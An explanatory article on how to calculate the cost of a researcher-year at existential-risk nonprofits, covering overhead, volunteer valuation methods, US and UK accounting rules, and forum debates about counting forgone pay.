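# What a researcher-year costs at existential-risk organisations, and how unpaid and underpaid work distorts comparisons

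## What the figure measures and who uses it

The cost of a researcher-year is the amount an organisation spends to keep one researcher working full time for one year. Donors and analysts apply it to nonprofits that study existential risks, meaning dangers that could kill all of humanity or permanently wreck its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Unlike a hospital, which can report how many patients it treated, these groups produce papers and briefings whose effect on the risk nobody can observe, so people often compare them by money and staff, which can be counted. Although the calculation is a single division, two careful people using the same accounts can get answers more than 50 percent apart.

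### Why people want it

A donor with $300,000 would like to know whether the gift pays for one more researcher at one institute or three at another. Published information is often not detailed enough to tell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that works on AI risk. A commenter on its appeal, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, asked for a list of outputs and budgets for the past several years, and suggested that MIRI could still give the number of work hours for projects too dangerous to describe. Hours and a budget are enough to calculate a cost per person-year even where the research stays secret.

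Founders and managers need the figure for planning. In a planning document, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses "baseline budget" to mean the cost of its existing commitments: salaries for current staff with their scheduled rises, software and the office lease. This excludes all hiring and any significant new project. A manager who wants to grow the organisation has to add the cost of each new person, and can use a per-person figure as a first estimate.

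Several modellers have tried to estimate how much one additional researcher reduces the chance of a catastrophe. They divide that estimate by what a researcher costs to give donors the reduction per dollar. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, for example, has a points system in which one extra person working on a problem with a total of 24 points reduces existential risk by 0.00001 percent. If that person costs $100,000, a million dollars pays for ten people and reduces the risk by 0.0001 percent. If the person costs $500,000, the same million pays for two people and reduces the risk by 0.00002 percent.

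An error in the cost therefore changes the result by the same factor, though it is rarely the largest error in this sort of model. Two points on the 80,000 Hours scale represent a factor of ten, so a fivefold error in the cost shifts the total by about 1.4 points. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or fewer between two problems as a close call and describes its per-person figures as "extremely approximate". A rough cost estimate is good enough for choosing between AI risk and malaria, but not between two AI institutes, whose costs may differ by less than a factor of two.

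The modeller also has to know how long the extra "person" works. The points table gives no period for the reduction in existential risk. A commenter on *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, a forum post with a model of risk averted per researcher, suggested counting research-years instead of researchers, which would settle the matter. The commenter's deeper worry was that the model treated the field's future size and one recruit's effect on that size as independent, although both depend on how soon advanced AI arrives. The commenter said this led to an "oddly high" chance of averting catastrophe, and proposed replacing the two estimates with one, the fraction by which one more person enlarges the field.

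Donors act on such conversions, or at least urge others to. One commenter on the post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* concluded that far less than $1 million a year for AI safety would do more expected good than $5 million to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. The strength of that conclusion depends partly on whether $1 million pays for two researcher-years or ten.

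### The terms

The terms are easier to follow using an imaginary institute with six full-time researchers, two half-time researchers and two full-time operations staff. Researchers earn $90,000 a year pro rata and operations staff earn $60,000. On-costs add 20 percent to every salary, and the institute spends another $180,000 on rent, legal work, fundraising and similar costs.

| Term | Meaning | At the imaginary institute |
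|---|---|---|
| Person-year | One person working full time for one year, or the same hours spread over several people | The two half-time researchers together supply one |
| Full-time equivalent (FTE) | Total hours worked divided by the hours of one full-time job | 9 FTE, of which 7 are researchers |
| Headcount | The number of people on the staff, whatever their hours | 10 |
| On-costs | What an employer pays for a worker beyond salary, such as payroll tax, pension and health insurance | $18,000 for a full-time researcher |
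| Overhead | Costs that belong to no single researcher; universities and funders call them indirect costs | $324,000: the $180,000 above plus $144,000 to employ the operations staff |
| Cash cost | The money an organisation spends in a year | $1,080,000 |
| Economic cost | Cash cost plus the value of resources the organisation uses without paying, including donated labour | $1,130,000 if a volunteer gives programming worth $50,000 |
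| Average cost | Total cost divided by all person-years | About $154,000 per researcher-year |
| Marginal cost | What one more person-year would cost | $120,000 if a new researcher needs only salary, on-costs and $12,000 of equipment and travel |

FTE is the usual unit for measuring the size of both a single employer and the whole field. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the 80,000 Hours estimate of the field from 300 FTE to 400. At 400 FTE, one more full-time worker enlarges the field by 0.25%, the kind of fraction the commenter on the risk model wanted.

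Marginal cost matters most to a donor because a new gift pays for additional work. It is often lower than average cost, since the office and the accountant are already in place. It can also be higher, for instance when the next hire requires a bigger office or when good candidates ask for more than current staff earn. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* estimated that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, which implies a marginal cost of $20,000 to $25,000. That figure is for a place on a training programme, so a donor should not treat it as the cost of a year's research.

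### The formula and the choices inside it

The basic calculation is:

cost per researcher-year = (researchers' salaries + their on-costs + overhead) ÷ researcher FTE

For the imaginary institute, this comes to ($630,000 + $126,000 + $324,000) ÷ 7, or about $154,000. Counting only pay would give $90,000. The most common source of confusion in casual discussion is that people hear "what a researcher costs" and think of a salary.

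Operations staff also complicate the calculation. Their pay belongs in the numerator, because researchers could not work without someone to run payroll and sign the lease. If the analyst also counts them in the denominator, the institute's cost falls to $120,000, or to $108,000 if the analyst divides by headcount. Dividing by all staff is a legitimate way to find the cost of an employee, but it is the wrong way to find the cost of research. It makes an organisation with a large support staff look cheaper, since every extra administrator on below-average pay lowers the average. Roles also overlap at small nonprofits, where a director may do research two days a week and an operations manager may edit papers, so someone has to estimate how they divide their time. Anyone arguing about what MIRI spends per head first has to establish which staff are being counted.

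The figure also depends on how many hours count as a year. Forty hours a week for fifty weeks makes 2,000 hours, while a contract with generous holidays and a shorter week may come to 1,800. Suppose the institute's seven researcher FTE work 1,800 hours each. An analyst who defines a person-year as 2,000 hours will count only 6.3, which raises the cost of each to about $171,000 even though total spending is unchanged. Long hours have the opposite effect, since researchers who work 55-hour weeks on a 40-hour contract cost little per hour even if the cost per position is ordinary. Few small organisations keep good enough records to show how many hours their researchers work. Sittler and Jacob L, in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, reported that Sittler's timer had recorded about 150 focused hours on a volunteer research project that the two of them ran. Sittler estimated that the true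 number was closer to 500, plus at least 200 less focused hours.

Budgets and accounts also give different figures. A budget records what an organisation plans to spend on the staff it hopes to have. If three of the institute's full-time research posts stay empty until July, the institute saves $162,000 in pay and on-costs but still owes the rent, so its actual cost per researcher-year is about $167,000 instead of the planned $154,000. Young organisations that are hiring quickly tend to miss their budgets in this way, so comparing one group's budget with another's audited accounts can be misleading.

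### Two early values and their units

The numbers people have used in models look very inconsistent. Two from around 2017, about $100,000 and $1.8 million, appear together in discussions of AI safety funding.

The lower one comes from the 80,000 Hours framework, as a by-product of a table for scoring how neglected a problem is. The table lists annual spending beside the number of full-time staff. The top row pairs $100,000 or less with one worker or fewer, and the next pairs $1 million with ten, down to $100 billion and a million workers. Every row gives $100,000 per worker per year. According to a note on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours wrote most of the text in 2017 and made quick updates in October 2019.

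The $100,000 ratio follows from using round powers of ten in both columns, and nothing on the page derives it from salaries or accounts. It covers every kind of worker on every kind of problem, from global health to factory farming. 80,000 Hours plainly did not expect real problems to match it, because the page includes instructions for when the two columns give different scores. Their example is a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time people, or $10 million a head. (The text gives that problem a score of 4 for its money, but the table would give it 2.) The $100,000 is therefore weak evidence of what a researcher cost in 2017, though it is a sensible order of magnitude.

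The higher value comes from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer group that Sittler directed between January and May 2017. The group had £10,000 to give away as effectively as possible, and it built quantitative models of four shortlisted organisations before choosing 80,000 Hours. For MIRI it used a cost of about $1.8 million per researcher over a whole career, from a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve with a long upper tail) between $1 million and $3 million. If those limits mark a 90 or 95 percent interval, the median is about $1.7 million and the mean about $1.8 million, so the project evidently used the mean. Sittler and Jacob L thought the models were the project's best work, but they called them "extremely speculative" and said the team had developed them in the last few weeks, after several members had gradually left.

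The Oxford figure of $1.8 million is per person, while the 80,000 Hours figure of $100,000 is per person per year, so the eighteenfold difference doesn't mean that Oxford thought researchers were eighteen times as expensive. Comparing the figures requires a career length. They match for a career of 18 years, but the Oxford figure comes to $60,000 a year over 30 years and $180,000 a year over ten. Discounting also changes the comparison. If a donor counts money spent later as worth 5 percent less for each year of delay, $1.8 million today would fund 30 years at about $117,000 a year, or ten years at about $233,000. Depending on these assumptions, which neither figure includes, the Oxford researcher costs less than the 80,000 Hours worker, the same, or more than twice as much.

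Another $100,000 figure in this literature is an estimate of what a researcher is worth, not what one costs. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked respondents to compare the value of various goods, including the creation of one new AI safety researcher and a gift of $1 million to a capable grantmaker who shared their values. The median answer made one researcher worth $125,000. The paper rounds this to $100,000 but warns that the estimates ranged widely and that there were reasons not to trust the median. A donor gains when a researcher is worth more than they cost, so using either figure in place of the other assumes away the comparison the donor needs to make.

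### An input, not a result

The cost of a researcher-year is the price of an input. It doesn't measure whether the researcher chose a good question or answered it. If one institute pays $150,000 for a researcher-year and another pays $75,000, the cheaper one is better value only if its average year of work is more than half as valuable as the other's. 80,000 Hours states that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Its page gives no data for that range, but even a three- or fourfold difference would outweigh most differences in cost between organisations.

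The quality of research is much harder to judge than its cost. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, once recommended $500,000 for MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research, and published its reasoning at length because it and others had found the work challenging to assess. If a professional funder struggles to judge quality, a private donor will be tempted to go by cost instead. This is least misleading when two groups hire similar people for similar work, because the quality of their research is then likely to differ less.

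The Oxford project shows how misleading the figure can be. Its two leaders put in roughly 800 hours between them, or 0.4 of a 2,000-hour person-year, and the running costs were about £500 for snacks, drinks and a final event. Even counting only their time, that is £1,250 in cash per person-year, far less than any institute that pays salaries could manage. Sittler guessed, with low confidence, that the project had done slightly more harm than good, mainly because of what else its director could have done with those months.

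## How costing rules value unpaid and underpaid work

The Oxford project's £1,250 per person-year is a cash cost, which values unpaid work at zero. An analyst can instead value each hour at replacement cost, which is what the organisation would have to pay a substitute, or at opportunity cost, which is what the worker gives up to do the work. Health economists use both, because many health programmes in poor countries depend on village volunteers. Accounting rules are narrower and determine how much of this work donors can see in a charity's published accounts. For a small institute with several volunteers, the choice of method can more than triple the calculated cost of a person-year.

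### Cash cost and economic cost

*What are economic costs and when should they be used* (Turner, Sandmann and colleagues, 2023) divides costing into three steps: list the resources a programme uses, measure how much of each it uses, and put a price on each. Financial cost, as the paper defines it, is close to cash cost, except that it spreads the price of equipment over the years of use. Economic cost differs mainly at the third step, where the analyst prices an hour of work at what it would have been worth in its best alternative use, whatever the programme paid for it. The two are separate measurements of the same programme, so an analyst should not add them together.

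Turner and colleagues recommend financial costs for budgeting and economic costs for judging value for money. A manager checking whether an institute's money will last until June should price volunteers at zero. But a foundation should put a price on their work when assessing whether the institute could double in size or whether another group could copy it, because new researchers may not be willing to work unpaid.

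The result also depends on whose costs the analyst counts and over what period. A costing for society as a whole includes the time patients spend travelling to a clinic, which the clinic's own costs leave out. Whether a donor should take the organisation's view or society's depends on who deserves credit for donated work. On the period, Turner and colleagues give the example of a health centre that has no other use for its building this year but could sell it in the longer term. Similarly, a graduate may give up little by volunteering over a free summer, but volunteering for five years means giving up the start of another career.

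Programmes against onchocerciasis, or river blindness, show how much costing rules can change a comparison. Volunteers in African villages hand out the drug ivermectin about once a year. According to the review *Economic evaluations of onchocerciasis interventions*, a treatment in Uganda had an economic cost of $0.78, including volunteers' time and the salaries of government staff, and a financial cost of $0.17, excluding both. In a Ghanaian study, the two figures were $0.45 and $0.39. Uganda's programme therefore looks less than half as expensive as Ghana's on financial costs but considerably more expensive on economic costs. The Ugandan prices are from 2004 and the Ghanaian ones from 2011, but adjusting for inflation would not change either ranking. Most of the studies in the review counted only financial costs.

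The Global Health Cost Consortium noted that reviewers had found it impossible to compare cost studies across places and years, because the methods varied so much and researchers explained them so poorly. *Reference case for estimating the costs of global health services and Interventions* (Vassall, Sweeney and colleagues, 2017) sets out the common standard the consortium produced in response. Donors need the same kind of consistency when they compare ratings from charity evaluators such as GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators, so they should first check whether the cost in each rating is only money spent or also includes volunteers' time and the pay that staff forgo.

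### Replacement cost

To find the replacement cost of volunteer research, an analyst counts the hours, identifies the type of work and looks up what an employer would pay for it. Statisticians can do this for whole countries with the survey in the International Labour Organization's *Manual on the Measurement of Volunteer Work* (2011). The survey collects volunteers' hours and type of work, and the manual's recommended valuation method uses these data. Many countries drew on the manual when they built their own survey tools after 2013, according to the United Nations Volunteers programme (UNV, 2022).

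Recording the type of work is important because one volunteer may do several kinds. If a mathematician spends 30 hours checking a proof and 10 hours setting out chairs for a conference, the 30 hours are valued at a researcher's wage and the 10 at a much lower one.

Turner, Toor and colleagues (2018) compare replacement cost with opportunity cost in *Valuing the Unpaid Contribution of Community Health Volunteers to Mass Drug Administration*. They consider replacement cost arguably the better measure of a volunteer's contribution from the programme's point of view, because it depends on the work and not on the volunteer's other prospects. But it assumes that a paid worker would need the same number of hours, and it ignores differences in quality, so it can overstate or understate the contribution. A volunteer who fits research around a job may need three weekends for something a full-time researcher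 finishes in a day, while a retired professor may be faster than anyone the institute could afford to hire.

The World Health Organization's guide to cost-effectiveness analysis, which the 2018 paper cites, recommends valuing volunteer labour at replacement cost when a programme cannot expect to keep it indefinitely. This applies to most volunteer researchers, since students graduate and people between jobs find work.

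The analyst also has to decide which employers' salaries to use when pricing a substitute. Another nonprofit, a university and an AI company may pay quite different salaries for similar skills, so a replacement cost means little unless the analyst names the market benchmark.

### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of the same work depends on who does it. An engineer who takes six months of unpaid leave to volunteer gives up half a year's salary. A student who volunteers for the summer may give up a café job, or only free time. If they write equally good papers, the replacement cost is the same, but the opportunity costs may differ by a factor of ten.

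Most researchers who value the time of village drug distributors use this method. Few of these volunteers have formal jobs, so researchers have to choose a wage to represent what the volunteers could have earned. Turner and colleagues found that some use a farm labourer's wage, others the average output of a farm worker, and others national income per head, which can be well above what anyone earns in a village. The choice has a large effect on the result. Their own estimate of the value of the time volunteers gave to the African Programme for Onchocerciasis Control ranged from $60 million to $90 million.

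Leisure is a further problem because it has no agreed price, and some economists argue that volunteers mostly give up leisure rather than paid work. Many analysts avoid the issue by valuing every hour as if the volunteer would otherwise have been working. *The economic value of time of informal care and its determinants*, a study of people who look after relatives without pay, instead priced leisure and unpaid work at €5.05 an hour. Carers gave up a lot of both, which is the main reason an hour of care came to only €5.40 by opportunity cost, compared with €15.90 by replacement cost. Over a year, the same care was valued at about €27,000 by the first method and €80,000 by the second. When carers were asked to put their own price on an hour, the answers came to €2.84 for what they would pay and €5.83 for what they would accept.

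Volunteers may also get something in return, such as a publication for a student's doctoral application or a reference for a job at an AI company. These benefits offset some, and possibly all, of the lost earnings. This lowers the net sacrifice without changing what the institute would have to pay a replacement.

In *The valuation of volunteer labor*, Bania and Leete add a third approach, organisational value, which is what the work is worth to the organisation that receives it. An institute might value a volunteer's literature review at $2,000 because that is the most it would have paid, even if a professional would have charged $10,000 and the volunteer gave up $5,000 in earnings.

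All of these methods need a reasonable count of hours. The 2018 paper on drug distributors describes three ways to get one. Questionnaires after the event rely on memory; observers may change how people behave and may miss some of the work; and diaries reduce memory errors but take more effort, so samples tend to be smaller. Estimates for one annual round of treatment ranged from 61 to 223 hours per volunteer. The work included reporting and talking to the community as well as handing out drugs. Hours are also hard to count in volunteer research. Sittler's estimate of the hours spent on the Oxford project was more than three times what the timer recorded, and the value assigned to the work would differ by the same factor.

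### Staff who accept low pay

Both methods also apply to employees who earn less than the market benchmark. Suppose a researcher earns $50,000, a substitute would earn $120,000, and the researcher's best other offer is $80,000. The researcher donates $70,000 a year at replacement cost, or $30,000 in forgone pay at opportunity cost. If an AI company offers the researcher $300,000, the forgone pay rises to $250,000, although the institute could still hire a substitute for $120,000. The analyst should also adjust on-costs, since payroll tax and pension contributions usually rise with salary.

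A low salary amounts to a donation only if the person could earn more elsewhere. Someone who earns $50,000 and could earn only $50,000 elsewhere gives up no pay, even if a richer institute pays its staff more. Valuing that person's work at the richer institute's rate assumes that the two organisations' staff are equally capable, and a donor may be trying to find out whether they are.

### Why a general hourly value fits research badly

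Many American charities skip these choices and use one national figure. Independent Sector, a US association of nonprofits, and the University of Maryland announced the latest value, $36.14 an hour, in April 2026 (Do Good Institute, *New Value of Volunteer Time Jumps to $36.14*, 2026). That was 3.9 percent more than the year before. The estimate starts from the average hourly earnings of private-sector workers, excluding farm workers and managers (Independent Sector, *Value of Volunteer Time*, 2026). The association planned to revise it once final 2025 wage data became available. The previous value, $34.79, included an extra 15.7 percent for fringe benefits, according to Points of Light, a nonprofit that promotes volunteering.

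The national figure of $36.14 an hour comes to $72,280 for a 2,000-hour year. The imaginary institute from the previous section spends $108,000 a year, or $54 an hour, on a full-time researcher's salary and on-costs. The national figure would therefore undervalue a volunteer researcher of the same quality by a third. It is almost exactly right for the institute's operations staff, who cost $36 an hour. Because the figure is a broad average of private-sector pay, it is reasonable for general office work but doesn't reflect the market for mathematicians or biosecurity specialists. The state versions adjust for location but have the same weakness.

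The national value can also be too high. An institute that pays researchers $50,000 plus 20 percent on-costs spends $30 an hour on each researcher. An analyst who valued its volunteers at $36.14 an hour would value them above the paid researchers who supervise them.

Independent Sector's *Volunteers Strengthen Communities and the Economy* describes the estimate as just one way to show what volunteers contribute, and notes that charities often use it for this. That makes it suitable for thanking volunteers in an annual report, but a donor comparing two research institutes needs a price for the particular work their volunteers do.

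### A worked comparison

Two invented institutes, A and B, illustrate how much the choice of method can change the result. A employs five researchers at $120,000 each, with on-costs of 20 percent and overhead of $200,000. B employs two researchers at $50,000 each and has three full-time volunteers. Its on-costs are also 20 percent, and its overhead is $150,000.

A has no volunteers, so its cost per person-year is simple to calculate. Salaries of $600,000, on-costs of $120,000 and overhead of $200,000 add up to $920,000. Dividing by five gives $184,000 per person-year, of which $144,000 is pay and on-costs and $40,000 is overhead.

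B spends $100,000 on salaries, $20,000 on on-costs and $150,000 on overhead, or $270,000 in all. The analyst can get four different figures from these amounts, depending on the choices they make.

| Method | Total cost | Person-years | Cost per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no adjustment needed | $920,000 | 5 | $184,000 |
| B, volunteers counted as people but priced at zero | $270,000 | 5 | $54,000 |
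| B, volunteers left out altogether | $270,000 | 2 | $135,000 |
| B, all labour priced at A's rate | $870,000 | 5 | $174,000 |
| B, each volunteer-year counted and priced as 0.4 of a staff-year | $610,800 | 3.2 | About $191,000 |

The $54,000 figure comes from mixing two methods. The volunteers add three person-years to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so B looks less than a third as expensive as A. The figure is accurate as B's cash spending per person, but B could hire another five people on the same terms only if it found three more full-time volunteers and two more researchers willing to work for $50,000.

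Leaving the volunteers out of both the cost and the researcher count gives $135,000 per researcher-year. This treats labour consistently, but it assigns all of B's overhead to two people when five use the office. Overhead is $75,000 per paid researcher at B, compared with $40,000 at A. If the volunteers do useful research, B's cash cost per year of research is below $135,000.

For the $174,000 figure, the analyst values everyone's work at what A pays, $144,000 a year including on-costs. The volunteers' work is worth $432,000. The two paid researchers each cost B $60,000, so each donates $84,000 of work, or $168,000 between them. Adding this $600,000 of donated labour to the $270,000 in cash gives $870,000. If the analyst counted only the volunteers' work as donated, the total would be $702,000, or $140,400 per person-year, and the $168,000 donated by the paid researchers would be wrongly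 treated as a saving by B.

With labour priced the same at both institutes, B is still $10,000 cheaper because its overhead is $30,000 per person and A's is $40,000. Any savings from how B operates, rather than from how little it pays, are included in that $10,000.

The last row drops the assumption that a volunteer-year is as productive as a staff-year. If a volunteer-year produces only 0.4 as much research, net of any time paid staff spend supervising, three volunteers supply 1.2 effective years and B has 3.2 in total. A substitute could replace each volunteer by working 0.4 of a year, so the analyst prices a volunteer-year at 0.4 × $144,000, or $57,600. Adding $288,000 for staff, $172,800 for volunteers and $150,000 for overhead gives $610,800, or $190,875 per effective year. B is now more expensive than A because it spreads the same overhead over fewer effective years.

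This calculation has a general form. If *w* is the benchmark cost of a staff-year, *H* is overhead, *s* is the number of paid researchers, *v* is the number of volunteers and *q* is the output of a volunteer-year as a fraction of a staff-year, then:

cost per effective year = *w* + *H* ÷ (*s* + *qv*)

Measured against A's $144,000, B breaks even when its overhead is $40,000 per effective year. That requires 3.75 effective years, or a *q* of about 0.58. B is cheaper than A only if *q* is higher than that.

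The reversal is fragile because it also depends on pricing B's people at A's salaries. With *q* still at 0.4, a benchmark salary below about $114,300 would make B cheaper again. That is only 5 percent less than A pays, and few analysts could defend a benchmark that precisely. Low productivity alone doesn't reverse the ranking, because at a *q* of 0.4, B's cash cost is about $84,000 per effective year, still less than half of A's.

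Opportunity cost would give different answers again. If each volunteer could have earned A's rate elsewhere, each gives up $144,000 a year, however little they produce, and B costs $870,000 ÷ 3.2, or about $272,000 per effective year. If the volunteers gave up nothing of value, and the paid staff could still have earned A's rate, B costs $438,000 ÷ 3.2, or about $137,000 per effective year. An analyst who can't find out what the volunteers would otherwise have done has no good way to choose between those two figures.

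### What published accounts leave out

A donor repeating this exercise would start with each institute's accounts, which treat donated labour differently depending on the country and even the document.

In the United States, under the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rule ASC 958-605, a nonprofit records donated services if they create or improve a non-financial asset such as a building. It also records them if they require specialised skills, come from people who have those skills, and would typically have to be bought if they were not donated. The accounting firm PwC gives the example of a lawyer who volunteers for a religious charity. The charity records his legal work in a boundary dispute, and it records his unskilled labour on a new hall because the hall is an asset. It does not record his time on the board or the taps he mends as an amateur plumber, even though it would otherwise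 have paid someone to mend them.

Volunteer research is a borderline case. The rule lists lawyers, nurses, teachers and other professionals, and PwC notes that in practice nonprofits often extend it to skills that require a licence or certificate, but AI safety researchers are not licensed. PwC's closest example is a university where members of religious orders teach without pay and meet the same standards as paid faculty. The university records the $2.5 million that paid teachers would have cost in salary and benefits, less any stipend, as both a contribution and an expense. An institute with an unpaid professor could make the same argument. The argument would be harder to make for a student who has taken a short course, since a volunteer with some training in teaching people to read does not count as a reading teacher.

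If B's volunteers qualified and B valued their work at the $60,000 it pays each of its own researchers, it would record $180,000 for the three volunteers. Its reported expenses would rise from $270,000 to $450,000, or $90,000 per person-year for five people. The $168,000 that the two paid researchers donate would not appear, because B records their salaries at the amount it pays.

When a parent or sister organisation provides its employees to a nonprofit free of charge, the nonprofit normally records what that organisation spent on them. PwC describes an exception for cases where this would badly distort the value of the work, such as when a corporation's finance chief keeps the books of its charitable foundation. The foundation can then use the replacement cost, which is the price of ordinary bookkeeping.

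US nonprofits also file a tax return, Form 990, which donors often use because it is public. Under IRS rules, nonprofits cannot report donated services, or discounts on services, as contributions on this form, even where accounting standards require them in the financial statements. The form's salary lines cover only what the organisation paid or provided. B's return would therefore show $270,000 for a year in which its audited accounts showed $450,000. Comparing the cost on one institute's return with the cost in another's accounts would be misleading.

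Volunteers can still appear elsewhere on the return. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Annual Reporting Requirements* says an organisation may describe their time in the section on its programmes. The first page also has a volunteer count, which a related page of the same guidance describes as a reasonable estimate of everyone who did any type or amount of volunteer work. If 40 people helped at B's annual conference for an afternoon, B would report 43 volunteers. Dividing its $270,000 by 43 volunteers and two employees would give $6,000 per person, a meaningless figure because the count ignores how long each person worked.

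UK charities follow a stricter rule. Under the Charities Statement of Recommended Practice (SORP) 2025, they must not count the work of general volunteers as income. The reasons given are that a charity might not hire anyone if the volunteers left, that volunteers may add to the work of paid staff instead of replacing it, and that their work has no comparable market price. Charities must also exclude trustees' time, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. This version of the SORP took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Azets' *The Charities Statement of Recommended Practice 2026*, a summary by an accountancy firm.

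An exception applies to people who donate work they normally charge for, such as an accountant who examines the charity's books or a programmer who builds its website. The charity records this work at the price it would have paid for something equally useful, or at nothing if it would not have bought the service. This is close to what Bania and Leete call organisational value. In the United States, by contrast, a nonprofit following PwC's guide records what it would have been charged, even if it could not have afforded the bill. Suppose an economist who normally charges for research gives B three months of work that B would never have bought. B would record nothing under the British rule, but under the American one it would record the full fee if organisations like it typically have to buy such work.

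The US and the UK both require some description of volunteering outside the main figures. A US nonprofit must state which programmes used donated services and how much it received, which it can give in hours. The standard also encourages it to estimate the value of services it did not record. A UK charity must explain the scale and nature of its volunteers' work in the trustees' annual report. Larger charities should also give the number of volunteers, and may give hours or the equivalent in staff. With hours or staff equivalents, a donor can include volunteers in a calculation like the one for B. These disclosures cover only donated services, so to account for underpaid staff a donor would have to compare salaries and job titles with a benchmark.

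## Whether a donor should count work that others give free

Christoph Hartmann, the founder of an AI productivity app, argued in 2026 that donors should consider forgone pay when they compare charities. The argument appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Hartmann treats forgone pay as a donation to the charity, so it belongs in the cost alongside everyone else's donations. Many replies disagreed, some objecting to how charities set pay and others to how analysts count it.

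### Forgone pay as a donation

Hartmann's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. Suppose it saves one life for EUR 3,000 in donations. If its staff earn as much as a company would pay them, the donors get all the credit for the life saved. If the staff accept EUR 100 less than that, they get 100/3,000 of the credit, or about 3 percent, and the donors get the other 97 percent.

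A commenter pointed out that saving the life then cost EUR 3,100, because the charity could have paid full salaries and received EUR 100 back from staff. The staff's share is 100/3,100, or 3.2 percent. The correction is tiny in this case, but it matters at an institute that relies mostly on unpaid or underpaid work. If donors gave EUR 3,000 and staff gave up another EUR 3,000 in pay, the original formula would assign all the credit to the staff, whereas dividing by the total cost of EUR 6,000 gives each side half.

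Forgone pay distorts comparisons most at small organisations, where the founders' salaries are a large part of the budget. Another commenter described a charity with a budget of $300,000 to $500,000 whose two founders each take $30,000 to $40,000 instead of a market salary of $80,000 to $100,000. Together they save the charity $80,000 to $140,000. The commenter said this cuts total costs by roughly 25 percent and inflates cost-effectiveness "by a corresponding amount".

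The 25 percent is about right. At the midpoints of the commenter's ranges, the founders save $110,000 on a budget that would be $400,000 at market pay, or 27.5 percent. But output per dollar rises by a larger percentage than costs fall. If a charity does the same work for 75 percent of the money, each dollar produces 33 percent more (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). Across the commenter's ranges, the increase could be anywhere from 19 to 88 percent.

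One founder told Hartmann that their charity looked less cost-effective than a competitor because the competitor's founders paid themselves less. Hartmann called this a race to the bottom that no charity can stop alone, because the first to report the pay its staff give up would look worse than its rivals. Hartmann proposed that large donors require every charity to report it. Hartmann later clarified that charities need not pay market salaries, as long as analysts use market salaries to calculate cost-effectiveness.

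Abramovitch and Austin (2025) had already used this approach for work on existential risk in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They estimated how many minutes of viewing each channel got per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message, and they asked creators who worked unpaid to put a market price on their time. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, had spent $100,000 in cash and about a year of work. Pricing that year at $100,000 doubled the cost and halved the minutes per dollar.

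A second creator, Michaël Trazzi, objected to having his unpaid weeks counted as a cost. He counted only the four weeks he was on a grant, at $2,000 a week, for a total of $8,000. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since Trazzi's first short video, or $26,000, which makes each minute of viewing 3.25 times as expensive. Abramovitch argued that creators could otherwise produce "gamed" figures by not paying themselves for a while. He also argued that people who start unpaid usually want a salary later, and that even those who never want one could be doing something else. The first of these two reasons concerns what donors will have to pay in future, and the second what society gives up now.

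Abramovitch and Austin's cost measure adds the value of creators' time but subtracts income from advertising and sponsorship. The podcast Cognitive Revolution, with estimated costs of $750,000 and revenue of $500,000, therefore has a net cost of $250,000, which is neither the money donors gave nor the full value of the resources the podcast used.

A charity's costs can omit work done by outside organisations as well as by volunteers and underpaid staff. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* (saulius, 2019) begins with the costs of other people's work, such as the money a government spends distributing vaccines that a charity has bought. A commenter on the 2026 post noted that effective altruist charities often rely on outside groups to research their ideas, evaluate them and raise money for them. An older charity may do all of this itself and look more expensive.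 If an analyst adds forgone pay but ignores outside help, the comparison will favour charities that get help from other organisations over those that get it from volunteers.

### Reasons to favour a charity that gets work free

Hartmann also argued that counting free work should change where donors give. Hartmann's example compared two imaginary animal charities that each save 1,000 chickens for EUR 1,000. One uses AI to produce its social media campaigns, and the other uses many volunteers. Hartmann credited the first charity's donor with all 1,000 chickens and the second's with perhaps 500, and concluded that donors should choose the first.

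A commenter who volunteers for a marine conservation group would choose the volunteer charity, because the donor saves 1,000 hens either way and the volunteers also get meaningful work and may win over their friends and families. The commenter is right that dividing the credit differently saves no extra hens. But the better choice depends on what the volunteers would do if the donor funded the AI campaigns. If they would save another 300 hens by campaigning in person, funding AI saves 1,300 and Hartmann's choice is better. If they would stay at home, the volunteer charity is at least as good, and better if the volunteers do win people over. Neither calculation uses the figure of 500.

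Hartmann has a stronger example, in which two charities raise the same amount of money but one needs ten times as many volunteers. Their cash costs are identical, so a donor has to count volunteers' time to have a reason to prefer the more efficient charity, and that reason holds only if the extra volunteers could do something useful elsewhere.

Another reply was that low salaries let charities hire more people. An institute with $600,000 for pay can employ six researchers at $100,000 or ten at $60,000, and the commenter thought that many well-qualified applicants could not get jobs at effective altruist organisations. Hartmann replied that willingness to accept low pay is a poor way to select people for hard-to-fill posts, such as biosecurity research. The commenter also expected staff who start on a market salary to donate less of it back than they would have forgone by accepting a lower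 one, just as fewer people become organ donors when they have to opt in. This is a good argument against raising salaries and asking for donations back, but an analyst can count forgone pay without changing anyone's salary.

A third commenter argued that a charity should ignore company salaries and pay whatever produces the most good per euro. Suppose nobody will take a post at EUR 100. At EUR 200 the best candidate produces 100 units of good, at EUR 300 the best produces 200, and at EUR 400 the best produces 210. The charity gets 0.5 units per euro at EUR 200, 0.67 at EUR 300 and about 0.53 at EUR 400, so it should pay EUR 300. Overhead would change this only if it exceeded EUR 1,700 per post.

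An analyst who compared these options by cost per person-year would prefer the EUR 200 candidate, who costs a third less but is only half as productive. Part of the race to the bottom comes from measuring staff instead of results. A donor who could measure results would not reward a charity for losing good people by underpaying them. That donor would still reward founders who do equally good work for less pay, which is the group Hartmann worries about.

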